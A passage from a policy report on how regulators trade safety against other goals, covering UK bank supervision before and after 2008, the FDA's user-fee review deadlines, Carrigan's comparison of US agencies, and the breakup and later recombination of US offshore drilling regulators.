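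The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes frequent political demands to avoid burdens that could make British financial companies less competitive. In June 2005 the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources US regulators devoted to supervising banks of similar size. According to City AM's *RBS REPORT*, six people supervised the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in August 2007, compared with 23 four years later. RBS came close to collapse in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it for a stake that was worth about £20 billion by December 2011.

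McCarthy's letter is unusually good evidence because in it a regulator presents thin supervision as a point in its own favour. The pressure seems to have come more from ministers than from the wording of the law. *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP* quotes a speech in which Ed Balls, an earlier City minister, said that nothing should put the "light touch" regime at risk. The pressure was real, although Hoban was attacking a rival party and the FSA had an interest in sharing the blame.

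The FSA's report also gives other causes. One was the FSA's focus on how banks treated their customers, which Gilad also blamed. Others were weak capital rules and a belief that financial markets corrected themselves, both of which regulators around the world shared. At the end of 2007, RBS had capital worth about 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets (which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones), using the stricter definition of capital adopted after the crisis. The post-crisis rules would have required at least 9.5 percent. US regulators had many more supervisors, yet several of the largest US banks also needed rescuing. The competitiveness duty was therefore at most a contributing cause, though it gave companies a legal basis for complaining about strict supervision.

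### Competition without competitiveness

In April 2013 two bodies replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, keeps banks and insurers sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets and how companies treat their customers. Neither had to consider the country's competitive position, but Parliament strengthened the duty to serve competition. Competition became one of the FCA's main objectives, and in March 2014 the PRA received a secondary objective to facilitate it.

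The regulators then made it easier to start a bank. They lowered the initial capital a new bank needed, let some banks obtain a licence before their systems were complete, and opened a unit in 2016 to guide applicants. Among the new banks, Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and Monzo from about 600,000 in 2018 to 5.8 million in 2022.

Their controls against financial crime did not keep up. The FCA fined Starling £29 million in 2024 and Monzo £21 million in 2025, and found that both had taken on high-risk customers after agreeing not to. But new banks were not the only ones with poor controls. In 2021 a court fined NatWest, a much older bank, £265 million for failing to prevent money laundering. No depositor lost money at Starling or Monzo.

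### The return of competitiveness

A 2023 law gave the PRA and the FCA a further secondary objective. They must facilitate the UK's international competitiveness and its medium- to long-term growth, "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", as quoted in the PRA's *Our secondary objectives*. According to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, the duty covers general policies and rules but not individual authorisation, supervision or enforcement decisions. A regulator can therefore cite the objective to loosen the rules for all banks, but not to supervise one bank more leniently.

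In July 2024 the FCA removed the requirement for shareholders to vote on many large transactions by listed companies, and said the new rules would allow more risk for the sake of growth. It has since changed the prospectus rules and given small investors more access to corporate bonds, as Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026) reports.

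The FCA also retreated on enforcement. In February 2024 it proposed naming more of the companies it was investigating, whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. Trade associations objected, partly on grounds of competitiveness, as did the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt. The FCA dropped the broad public-interest test in 2025. It later acknowledged that its plan had surprised much of the industry, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA letter to Financial Services Regulation Committee on lessons learned* (2026). Naming companies earlier could have warned customers but also damaged companies that had done nothing wrong.

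In a letter to the same House of Lords committee, Woods (2026), then head of the PRA, listed its changes:

- Small domestic lenders can use simpler capital rules from January 2027. More than 65 of about 80 eligible firms have opted in.
- The average time to approve a senior manager fell from 62 days to 28 in about a year.
- Fewer reporting requirements should save banks about £26 million a year.
- The PRA proposed letting individual lenders make more than 15 percent of their new mortgages at high multiples of income, while keeping that limit for the market as a whole.

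Faster approvals and fewer forms don't have to reduce protection if the checks remain thorough and nobody needed the deleted data. The mortgage proposal involves a clearer trade-off, because some lenders would take on more borrowers who could struggle to repay.

The PRA and FCA also reversed part of the response to the RBS failure. The foreword to the FSA report had suggested making senior bankers wait longer for their bonuses, so that they would lose more money if their bank failed. In October 2025 the regulators cut the longest waiting period for senior managers from eight years to four.

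### What Parliament asked for

Most parliamentary pressure has been for more growth rather than more caution. In June 2025 the Lords committee's *Growing pains* criticized the regulators for being too averse to risk. The UK Parliament's *List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by the committee's chair, Baroness Noakes, and two other peers to change the objective so that the regulators would only have to consider international standards, not align with them.

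In Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate* (2026), a peer who wanted lighter regulation argued that regulators might resist it because they would still get the blame if a serious risk materialized. The peer said ministers should therefore state how much risk is acceptable and share responsibility for the result.

The new objective seems to have caused some goal ambiguity inside the PRA. The Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach* (2024) recommended ensuring that staff had a consistent understanding of the objective and what they had to do to support it. The GlobalCapital opinion article *FCA and PRA’s growth objective is not fit for purpose* (2025) called on the government to clarify the objective or scrap it.

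A new Financial Services and Markets Bill has a clause that would end one of the regulators' other duties, which is to have regard to a list of regulatory principles. The Lords committee feared that this would remove almost all of the regulators' accountability to Parliament (Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes letter*, 2026). The government says the bill also extends the requirement for annual reports on competitiveness and growth (Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*). The bill was still in the House of Commons in late November 2026 (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

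### Whether protection fell

The PRA's *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026) gives several measures of financial strength. In the table, core capital is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and liquidity is a bank's cash and easily sold assets as a percentage of what it could lose in 30 days of stress.

| Measure | Late 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Core capital, major banks | 15.0 | 14.7 |
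| Core capital, smaller banks | 18.1 (mid-2024) | 18.1 |
| Liquidity, major banks | 151 | 146 |
| Liquidity, smaller banks | 269 | 277 |
| Life insurers' capital (percent of requirement) | 215.4 | 201.0 |
| Other insurers' capital (percent of requirement) | 217.2 | 222.6 |

These figures show no general fall in protection. Cushions are slightly thinner at major banks and life insurers but unchanged or thicker at smaller banks and other insurers, and all these groups remain well above the minimum. The PRA's staff fell by only nine, to 1,521, although the number supervising British banks and building societies fell from 287 to 275.

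Some of the loosening has yet to take effect. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for banks' main capital by one percentage point, to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. It cited better risk measurement and the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system. Woods equates the new benchmark with core capital of about 11 percent. If the major banks let their core capital fall to that level from 14.7 percent, they would have a quarter less of it to absorb losses. The committee wants banks to feel less need to hold capital above their requirements, so some decline is likely.

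Capital ratios can also make a bank look safer than it is. RBS reported a ratio of 7.3 percent at the end of 2007, under the looser definition used then. Harm to consumers takes even longer to appear. British banks paid out about £38 billion for mis-selling payment protection insurance, mostly after 2011, but they had sold many of the policies years earlier.

The benefits are also hard to see. In the PRA's survey of the companies it regulates, 56.4 percent agreed in 2025 that its approach made the UK an attractive place to do business, compared with 57.3 percent in 2024. The small fall means little because the 2025 survey went to nearly twice as many companies, but there is no sign of a rise.

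The regulators' reports cover their activity more than their trade-offs. The FCA's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective* lists its rules for 2025-26, including those on its annual fees, and the objectives they serve. It explains how a rule is meant to help growth, but not how much protection the FCA would give up for that growth.

### Does competition itself make companies less safe?

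Michael Keeley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that competition had made US banks reckless. A bank with few rivals has a valuable licence, because it can expect good profits for years. Its owners lose the licence if the bank fails, so they have a reason to be careful.

Suppose a bank has $30 million of capital and a licence worth $50 million. It considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $100 million. If the gamble fails, the owners lose their $30 million of capital, and deposit insurance covers the rest of the loss. They also lose the licence, which brings their own loss to $80 million. On average the gamble costs them $10 million, so they refuse it. If new competition cuts the value of the licence to $10 million, they stand to lose only $40 million, and the gamble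 earns them $10 million on average. Raising the bank's capital to $60 million would make them refuse it again.

Keeley tested this on large US bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. He used the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a sign of how much its protected position was worth. The ratio fell as states let banks open more branches and enter each other's markets. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests depositors considered them safer. His theory could help explain why yearly bank failures rose from about 10 in 1981 to about 200 in 1988.

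But many of those failures followed falls in oil, farm and property prices. A low market value can also be a sign that a bank is already in trouble, though that would not explain the link with state laws. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (1996) that the quality of bank loans improved after states relaxed their branching rules. Klaus Schaeck, Martin Cihak and Simon Wolfe compared 45 countries in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* (2009) and found fewer banking crises where competition was stronger. This may be because banks with little competition charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. On balance, the evidence doesn't show that competition generally makes banks less safe.

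The evidence is stronger for companies that sell safety checks. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013). Drivers choose where to have their cars tested, and most want to pass. Facilities with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New facilities also seemed to be lenient in order to win business.

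These are correlations, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways. But garages lost customers who failed the test, which is direct evidence of a motive to pass them. Limits on the price of a test probably made the problem worse, because garages that could not compete on price could still attract drivers with an easy pass.

An experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this explanation (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then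 cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from ending the plants' choice of auditor.

Competition seems most dangerous when customers want leniency and other people suffer the harm, as with car exhaust. Airline passengers, by contrast, have good reason to avoid an unsafe airline. US airlines' fatal accident rate kept falling after Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, although safety regulation stayed in place.

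### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects both competition and consumers, and the two goals often align. Congress created it in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 expanded its mandate to cover unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. Each goal has its own bureau, but the same commissioners vote on both kinds of case and the same economists advise on them. A false advertisement cheats buyers and takes sales from honest rivals, so one case can serve both goals.

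The FTC tested a supposed conflict between competition and patient protection in eye care. In the 1970s many states restricted advertising by optometrists, who argued that price competition would lead to careless examinations. FTC economists sent trained subjects to buy examinations in cities with different rules. They reported in 1980 that prices were lower where optometrists could advertise, and that examinations there were no less thorough on average. Since 1978 the FTC has also required eye doctors to give patients their prescriptions, which protects patients and lets other sellers compete for their business.

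The goals conflict more often on privacy. Forcing a large online platform to share users' data with smaller rivals could strengthen competition but expose the data to misuse. The FTC's consumer work mostly concerns deception, and preventing deception also helps competition by keeping buyers informed, so its record is a weaker guide to dangers that fall on people who never bought the product.

Even when an agency's goals don't conflict, work on one can take staff away from another. Companies must report large mergers to the government before completing them, and the FTC and the Justice Department usually have 30 days to decide whether to investigate further. In fiscal 2021 companies reported 3,520 mergers, more than twice as many as the year before. Fraud investigations rarely have such deadlines, so a surge in mergers could draw staff away from them, although the FTC's separate consumer protection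 bureau reduces that risk somewhat.

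## Which goal usually wins when many agencies are compared?

Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies to avoid looking only at those that had failed. Agencies that combined regulation with other work were worse at meeting their goals than the rest. But their regulation did no worse, on average, than their other work.

### Scores for 144 agencies

The comparison relies on the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's administration used from 2002 to 2008 to link budgets to results. Examiners at the White House Office of Management and Budget worked with each agency to rate its programmes on purpose and design, planning, management, and results. The results score made up half of the overall grade and measured how far a programme had met its goals. Carrigan used only this score, because a well-designed programme can still fail to meet its goals.

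He collected results for 1,062 programmes, covering nearly everything the federal government did. He then averaged each agency's results into a score out of 100, giving more weight to programmes with more money. An agency counted as a combined regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants or research. The last column of the table comes from a separate staff survey.

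| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who were very clear about how their work served the agency's goals (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3 |
| Combines both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1 |

Combined regulators scored 9 points below the average for all the other agencies. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and for experts' ratings of how liberal or conservative it was. It was also 9.5 points when he instead compared agencies within the same department, which removes differences between departments.

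The political adjustment matters because the scores came from a Republican White House, and agencies that experts considered conservative scored higher. A political difference about the size of the one between the Departments of Labor and the Interior was associated with an 11-point difference in score, which is larger than the gap for combined regulators. Carrigan argues that this bias would distort his result only if combined regulators also tended to be more liberal, and he adjusted for that possibility. But the adjustment is rough because the experts mostly rated whole departments.

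The scores also depend on how ambitious the goals were, since an agency could score well by meeting easy targets. However, the budget office had to approve changes to strategic goals, and agencies had to consult outsiders about them.

Carrigan tested six other kinds of programme, including loans, research and several types of grant. Only one, services that federal employees provided directly to the public, was associated with significantly lower scores when agencies combined it with other work.

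### Whether regulation lost out

Carrigan's data give little support for the view of many critics that combined regulators' other work generally crowds out regulation. Within the 38 combined regulators, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and other programmes 48.2. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did not score noticeably better or worse.

The two averages could match even if half of the combined regulators sacrificed regulation and the other half sacrificed their other work.

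Comparing each kind of programme with single-purpose agencies gives a slightly different result. Regulatory programmes in combined agencies scored 14 points below agencies that only regulate, while the other programmes scored 8 points below agencies that don't regulate. Combining the two may therefore weaken regulation more. But only 11 agencies did nothing except regulate, so the difference between 14 and 8 could easily be chance.

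The data also can't show whether another goal took priority over safety within a single programme. A utility commission that sets prices and inspects pipelines would count as purely regulatory if all its programmes were regulatory, even though its goals conflict. And some regulatory programmes have little to do with safety.

### Staff who are unsure of their priorities

Goal ambiguity is the usual explanation for poor performance by agencies with several goals. To test this explanation, Carrigan used a government survey that more than 200,000 federal employees completed in 2006 and again in 2008. He calculated the share of employees in each agency who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities".

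Agencies with clearer goals performed better. An increase of 7 percentage points in clarity went with a performance score about 4 points higher. But combined regulators were only about 3 percentage points below the other agencies in clarity, so clarity could not explain much of their poor performance. Allowing for it reduced their performance gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, or by 14 percent.

Even that small effect is uncertain, because when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, clarity made almost no difference to performance and the gap did not shrink. He measured ambiguity with a single survey question, which is crude, although he got similar results when he added two questions about how well managers communicated and reviewed goals. He suggests that poor coordination explains part of the rest of the gap, as it did at the offshore drilling regulator.

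Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, measured ambiguity differently. According to Carrigan, they examined the plans and reports that agencies had to send to Congress, instead of asking staff how clear the goals were. They distinguished several kinds of ambiguity:

- Directive ambiguity is uncertainty about how to turn a mission into specific actions.
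- Evaluative ambiguity is uncertainty about how to judge progress.
- Priority ambiguity is uncertainty about which goals come first.

Chun and Rainey compared their measures of ambiguity with a survey of federal employees about management, customer service, productivity and the quality of work. They found that all four were worse in agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity. Priority ambiguity was less consistently linked to performance, though it went with less effective management.

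Vague goals may therefore hurt an agency's performance more than having several goals does. This fits the multitask theory, in which problems arise when one goal is harder to measure than another. But the study relied on employees' opinions of how well their agencies performed, and agencies with vague goals may also have harder jobs.

### Helping and policing the same people

Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, mainly because they were more likely to face a support-and-restrain conflict. Staff in these agencies were less sure how their work related to the agency's priorities, which helps to explain the poor results.

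An agency that lends money to farmers and limits their use of pesticides has such a conflict, but one that lends to farmers and inspects mines does not. The risk of conflict rises quickly with the number of programmes because each new one can clash with any of the others. Suppose each pair of programmes has a 5 percent chance of pulling in opposite directions on the same target, independently of the other pairs. An agency with three programmes has three pairs and a 14 percent chance of at least one conflict, while an agency with ten has 45 pairs and a 90 percent chance.

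This suggests that reformers should look for support-and-restrain conflicts instead of breaking up every agency with many duties. Carrigan warns that the usual remedies have drawbacks. Leaders who rank the goals may neglect the lower ones, and those who separate the conflicting missions may find it harder to coordinate them. The formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) supports his earlier argument that one agency can do better than two when separation would make coordination harder.

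None of these studies could assign goals to agencies at random. Legislators may combine jobs because a problem is complicated, and a complicated problem would lower an agency's score however they organized the work. Carrigan's estimates imply that the average combined regulator would score about 20 percent higher if it did not mix regulation with other work, but a real agency might gain much less from a split. On the other hand, if politicians had already broken up the worst combined regulators, the studies would understate the harm of combining goals.

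### Why the FDA was cautious

The FDA, the US drug regulator, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that safety usually loses. A company can't sell a new drug in the country until the FDA approves it. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the agency faced complaints that its approvals were too slow.

The FDA's caution had a famous success in 1960, when a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug was already on sale in Europe, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award in 1962, and Congress strengthened the drug laws that year.

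An official who approves a good drug a year early rarely gets similar attention, because nobody can tell which patients would have died without it. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 2,000 people. Another year of tests would show whether it has the side effect. Waiting would mean 1,000 deaths, while approving the drug now would mean 200 on average. But an official who gets full blame for deaths from the side effect and only a tenth of the blame for deaths from the delay would count those 1,000 deaths as 100, and would wait.

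Delay became more visible when patients organized. People with AIDS campaigned for faster access to experimental drugs, and in October 1988 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. Drug companies also wanted quicker decisions, but dying patients made the harm caused by waiting much harder to ignore.

### Fees, deadlines and rushed approvals

In 1992 Congress gave both groups much of what they wanted by passing the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes as a bargain. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use them to hire more reviewers and work faster. The agency had to review nine out of ten applications within the time limit, which was six months for priority drugs and 12 months (later ten) for standard ones.

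The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed these targets. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals showed no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak in approvals moved too, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

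#### Safety after approval

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether these approvals were less safe. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They initially reported such problems for 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of others.

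The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these figures. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, approval near a deadline would be normal rather than a sign of haste. The two sides must have counted differently, because the revised study placed only 88 of its 314 drugs near a deadline.

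Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had also left out many. KFF Health News reports that the corrected figures were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent. The corrected result still points to a risk, but it would change if researchers classified a few drugs differently.

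The later study by Carpenter and colleagues is stronger because it adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority status. It covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for the rest. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

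The comparison probably reflects some harm from rushing. Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more harm later, but the comparison group included drugs that ran past the deadline, and many of the most difficult drugs should be among those.

The damage may occur in the last weeks of a review, when staff consult outside experts and settle the wording of the label. FDA staff told a government inspector in 2003 that they had too little time for this work. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an expert committee. They attribute the agency's behaviour to how quickly people notice each mistake. A missed deadline is obvious at once and could soon cost the agency money, while a poor decision may go unnoticed for years, or forever.

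#### Whether fees were to blame

Rushed approvals also occur where no fee depends on them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major national holidays. An earlier version of the paper reports that drugs approved before these informal deadlines had more harmful effects, including deaths.

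Target dates therefore probably do more harm than the source of the money. Carrigan and Poole note that researchers have found relatively little evidence for the common fear that funding a regulator through fees leads to capture. But fees made the FDA's deadlines harder to ignore, because the agency needed Congress to keep renewing the law that let it collect the fees.

Faster reviews may still have prevented more deaths than they caused. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken away no more than about 56,000. The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly that spring, which suggests it did not think every on-time decision was worth the risk.

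### Conditions that favour each goal

The FDA became faster while keeping the same basic duty to protect patients, because Congress and organized patients had put more pressure on it to avoid delay. Whether safety or speed wins depends on the conditions, and the table below lists those that have favoured each at the FDA and the other agencies in this history.

Measurability and political backing have the strongest evidence, because they help explain priorities at many different agencies. The evidence on time horizons is weaker, since few researchers have followed what happens to officials after a slow-moving harm appears. Carrigan's scores can't show how much each condition matters, and several conditions often change together. After a disaster, for example, safety failures become more visible just as politicians start to demand stricter rules.

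| Condition | Safety or another protective goal tends to win when | Revenue, growth, low prices or speed tends to win when |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Officials can count the harm and trace its cause, as with workplace accidents | Only the competing goal is easy to count, as with timber sales in the national forests |
| Visible failure | People can identify the victims and the decision that hurt them, as with a dangerous drug | Delay or cost is noticed before danger, as with a missed drug deadline or a higher electricity bill |
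| Organized constituency | People who want protection can campaign or sue, as environmental groups did over the spotted owl | Those who want a quick or lenient decision are better organized, as with Britain's banks before 2008 |
| Political backing | Politicians demand caution, as in Japan after Fukushima | Politicians demand output, as with offshore oil before 2010 |
| Time horizon | Harm would appear while the responsible officials are still in their jobs | The gains come this year and the harm may take decades, as with old gas pipelines |

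## Which legal remedies stop one goal from displacing another?

Lawmakers can try to stop one goal from displacing another by splitting up the agency, ranking its goals or protecting a unit inside it. They can also let other agencies comment on its decisions or veto them, or require it to publish figures on the goal it neglects. Few of these remedies have had a fair test, because governments often adopt them after a disaster, along with more money and stricter rules.

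### Breaking up the Minerals Management Service

Structural separation gives conflicting goals to different bodies, so that the head of a safety body cannot trade safety for revenue or growth. The conflict moves to the officials above both bodies, or into negotiations between them, where outsiders may find it easier to see.

GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) describes how the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In May 2010 the department assigned royalty collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue. In October 2011 it divided the rest of the agency between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handles safety.

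The split created extra work. The leasing bureau reviewed a company's exploration plan and the safety bureau reviewed its drilling permit, so the two needed written agreements on who did what. They also had trouble hiring staff and running their computer systems, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012).

Some safety work improved. The department's database had lacked correction dates for about half of the violations that inspectors found in the Gulf of Mexico between 2000 and September 2011. By September 2014, about 99 percent of the 104,126 violations in a new system had a date on which the company fixed the problem or the bureau withdrew the citation. The department had also gained a net 37 inspectors since the disaster, a large increase on the roughly 55 who had covered the Gulf before it.

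Other weaknesses remained after the split. In 2016 GAO found that the safety bureau still investigated accidents under policies from before the disaster and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. The bureau had hired a consultant to assess its oversight and design enforcement tools, but had not acted on either piece of work. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff* describes several management initiatives that the bureau's leaders had started since 2013 but not completed. GAO's Frank Rusco still saw much progress overall and credited regional staff more than their leaders.

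The restructuring of offshore oversight took almost ten years to satisfy auditors. They removed it from their list of the government's most troubled programmes in GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2021), after the bureau's director had led more than 180 reforms. They still doubted that the Interior Department was collecting its fair share of oil and gas revenue. Creating a separate office for royalties had not solved this problem, which had led to the old agency's creation in 1982.

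It is harder to tell whether drilling became safer. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) judged that the industry had become considerably better at managing the risk of a catastrophe, but lacked the data to quantify that risk. Fires and leaks were generally rare but varied from year to year without a clear trend. The lack of a second Deepwater Horizon is also weak evidence of improved safety, because such disasters are rare.

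The committee attributed the progress to new safety-management rules, stricter requirements for controlling wells, better data and inspections aimed at the greatest risks. Congress also gave the safety bureau more money. An undivided agency might have made much the same progress with the same rules and money, so it is unclear how much the split contributed.

Separation also did not protect the safety bureau from political pressure. In 2019, during President Trump's first term, the bureau loosened some of the well-control rules it had adopted in 2016. Separate bodies overseeing nuclear power after 1974 and wildfire safety in California had similar problems, although Japan's new nuclear regulator has been much stricter than the old one.

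### Putting leasing and safety back together

The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would recombine the leasing and safety bureaus. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the new Marine Minerals Administration on July 10 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Royalty collection stays in its separate office.

In its order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior argues that the two bureaus duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff, and that a single bureau can use its experts better. This is plausible, since auditors found coordination problems in 2012. The department also argues that the disaster's root causes were mainly companies' operational failures, not the old agency's organization.

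That second argument leaves out the presidential commission's finding that making one office responsible for both leasing and safety had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals", as reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

The department kept royalties separate to avoid a conflict of interest. Yet Carrigan's evidence suggests that royalty staff had little to do with inspectors even before 2010, while leasing staff worked in the same division as the inspectors. The merger therefore reunites inspection with leasing, which had been more closely linked to it than royalty collection was.

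The merger also coincides with the administration's proposal to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, although Burgum told Congress he wanted "more inspectors". The order requires the new bureau's director to expand and modernize the inspection programme and to report on it within a year. Leading Democrats have asked GAO to investigate the merger, which the commission's lead investigator called "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore energy regulator, thinks a merged agency could still focus on safety if the department designs it properly.

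In August the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The Trump administration had tried this once before, when the bureaus were separate, so the merger is unlikely to be the main reason.

The split was easy to reverse because an interior secretary had made it by order, and a later secretary could undo it with a new order. A president who wanted to reunite nuclear safety with nuclear promotion would need Congress to change the law.

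### Ranking the goals in law

When a law ranks an agency's goals, the staff know which goal takes priority, and outsiders can enforce the ranking in court. Such a ranking protected the EPA's soot limit from the agency's own leaders. But Congress made safety the Federal Aviation Administration's highest priority in 1996, and the agency still oversaw the Boeing 737 MAX poorly.

US national wildlife refuges show what can happen when a law ranks goals but nobody enforces the ranking. Since 1966 the law had allowed other uses of a refuge only if they were compatible with its main purpose, which was usually to protect wildlife. In 1989 congressional auditors reported that managers at nearly 60 percent of refuges considered at least one activity there harmful to wildlife. Some managers had given in to local pressure, and others did not fully control the land or water. Environmental groups sued in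 1992, and the government agreed to review the harmful uses. In 1997 Congress required managers to justify each use in writing and let the public comment first.

An agency that follows a ranking of its goals may neglect the lower ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Coast Guard put port security first, and its ships and aircraft spent far fewer hours on stopping drug smuggling. When Congress moved the Coast Guard into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it barred any significant reduction in the service's ability to carry out its other missions. Congressional auditors reported in 2004 that results in most of these missions had held steady despite the lost hours, but that the Coast Guard could not clearly explain why. An agency that doesn't know how hours affect results may not notice when a lower goal begins to suffer.

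The wording of a ranking affects how much a regulator must sacrifice the lower goals. Suppose a regulator must choose between two designs for a plant. One costs $1 billion and has a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100,000. The other costs $100 million and has a risk of 1.1 in 100,000. A strict ranking of safety above cost requires the first design, although the extra $900 million lowers the yearly risk by only one in a million. If the law instead set a maximum risk of 2 in 100,000, the regulator could choose the cheaper design. Such a limit lets the regulator consider other goals once a design meets it, but the legislature or the regulator must decide how much risk to accept.

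### A protected unit inside the agency

An agency can keep all its goals but give the weaker one its own staff, budget and head. Specialists can then raise a problem without first persuading a manager who is responsible for the competing goal.

The offshore safety bureau tried a limited version of this in 2011. Two investigations had found that its predecessor's focus on oil and gas development might have harmed the environment. The bureau therefore created an environmental division whose field staff reported to a chief at headquarters instead of regional managers. In February 2015 it put the field staff back under the regional directors. GAO found no explanation for the reversal in the bureau's planning documents and no assessment of the risk.

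The arrangement had lasted less than four years. Reversing it may have done little harm, since auditors were satisfied with the bureau's progress on environmental compliance by 2021. But the case shows that a unit is poorly protected if its only protection is a reporting line that managers can change.

An independent source of funds can provide stronger protection. Carrigan and Poole report that many researchers consider it the most important support for an agency's independence, because politicians can otherwise control the agency through its budget. The same reasoning applies to a unit within a larger agency, whose head can control the unit through its budget. Choosing the unit's head involves a trade-off, because agencies run by career officials tend to perform better, while political appointees follow their overseers' wishes more closely.

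A protected unit also needs the power to make decisions. When the painkiller Vioxx left the US market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, the FDA already had a separate office that monitored drugs on sale. But that office mainly gave advice, and the office that had approved a drug decided what to do about that drug. Congressional auditors concluded in 2006 that the FDA lacked a clear process for making these decisions. Moving the safety office out of the FDA could have given it more independence, but might have cut it off from reviewers who knew the drugs well.

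### Comments from other agencies

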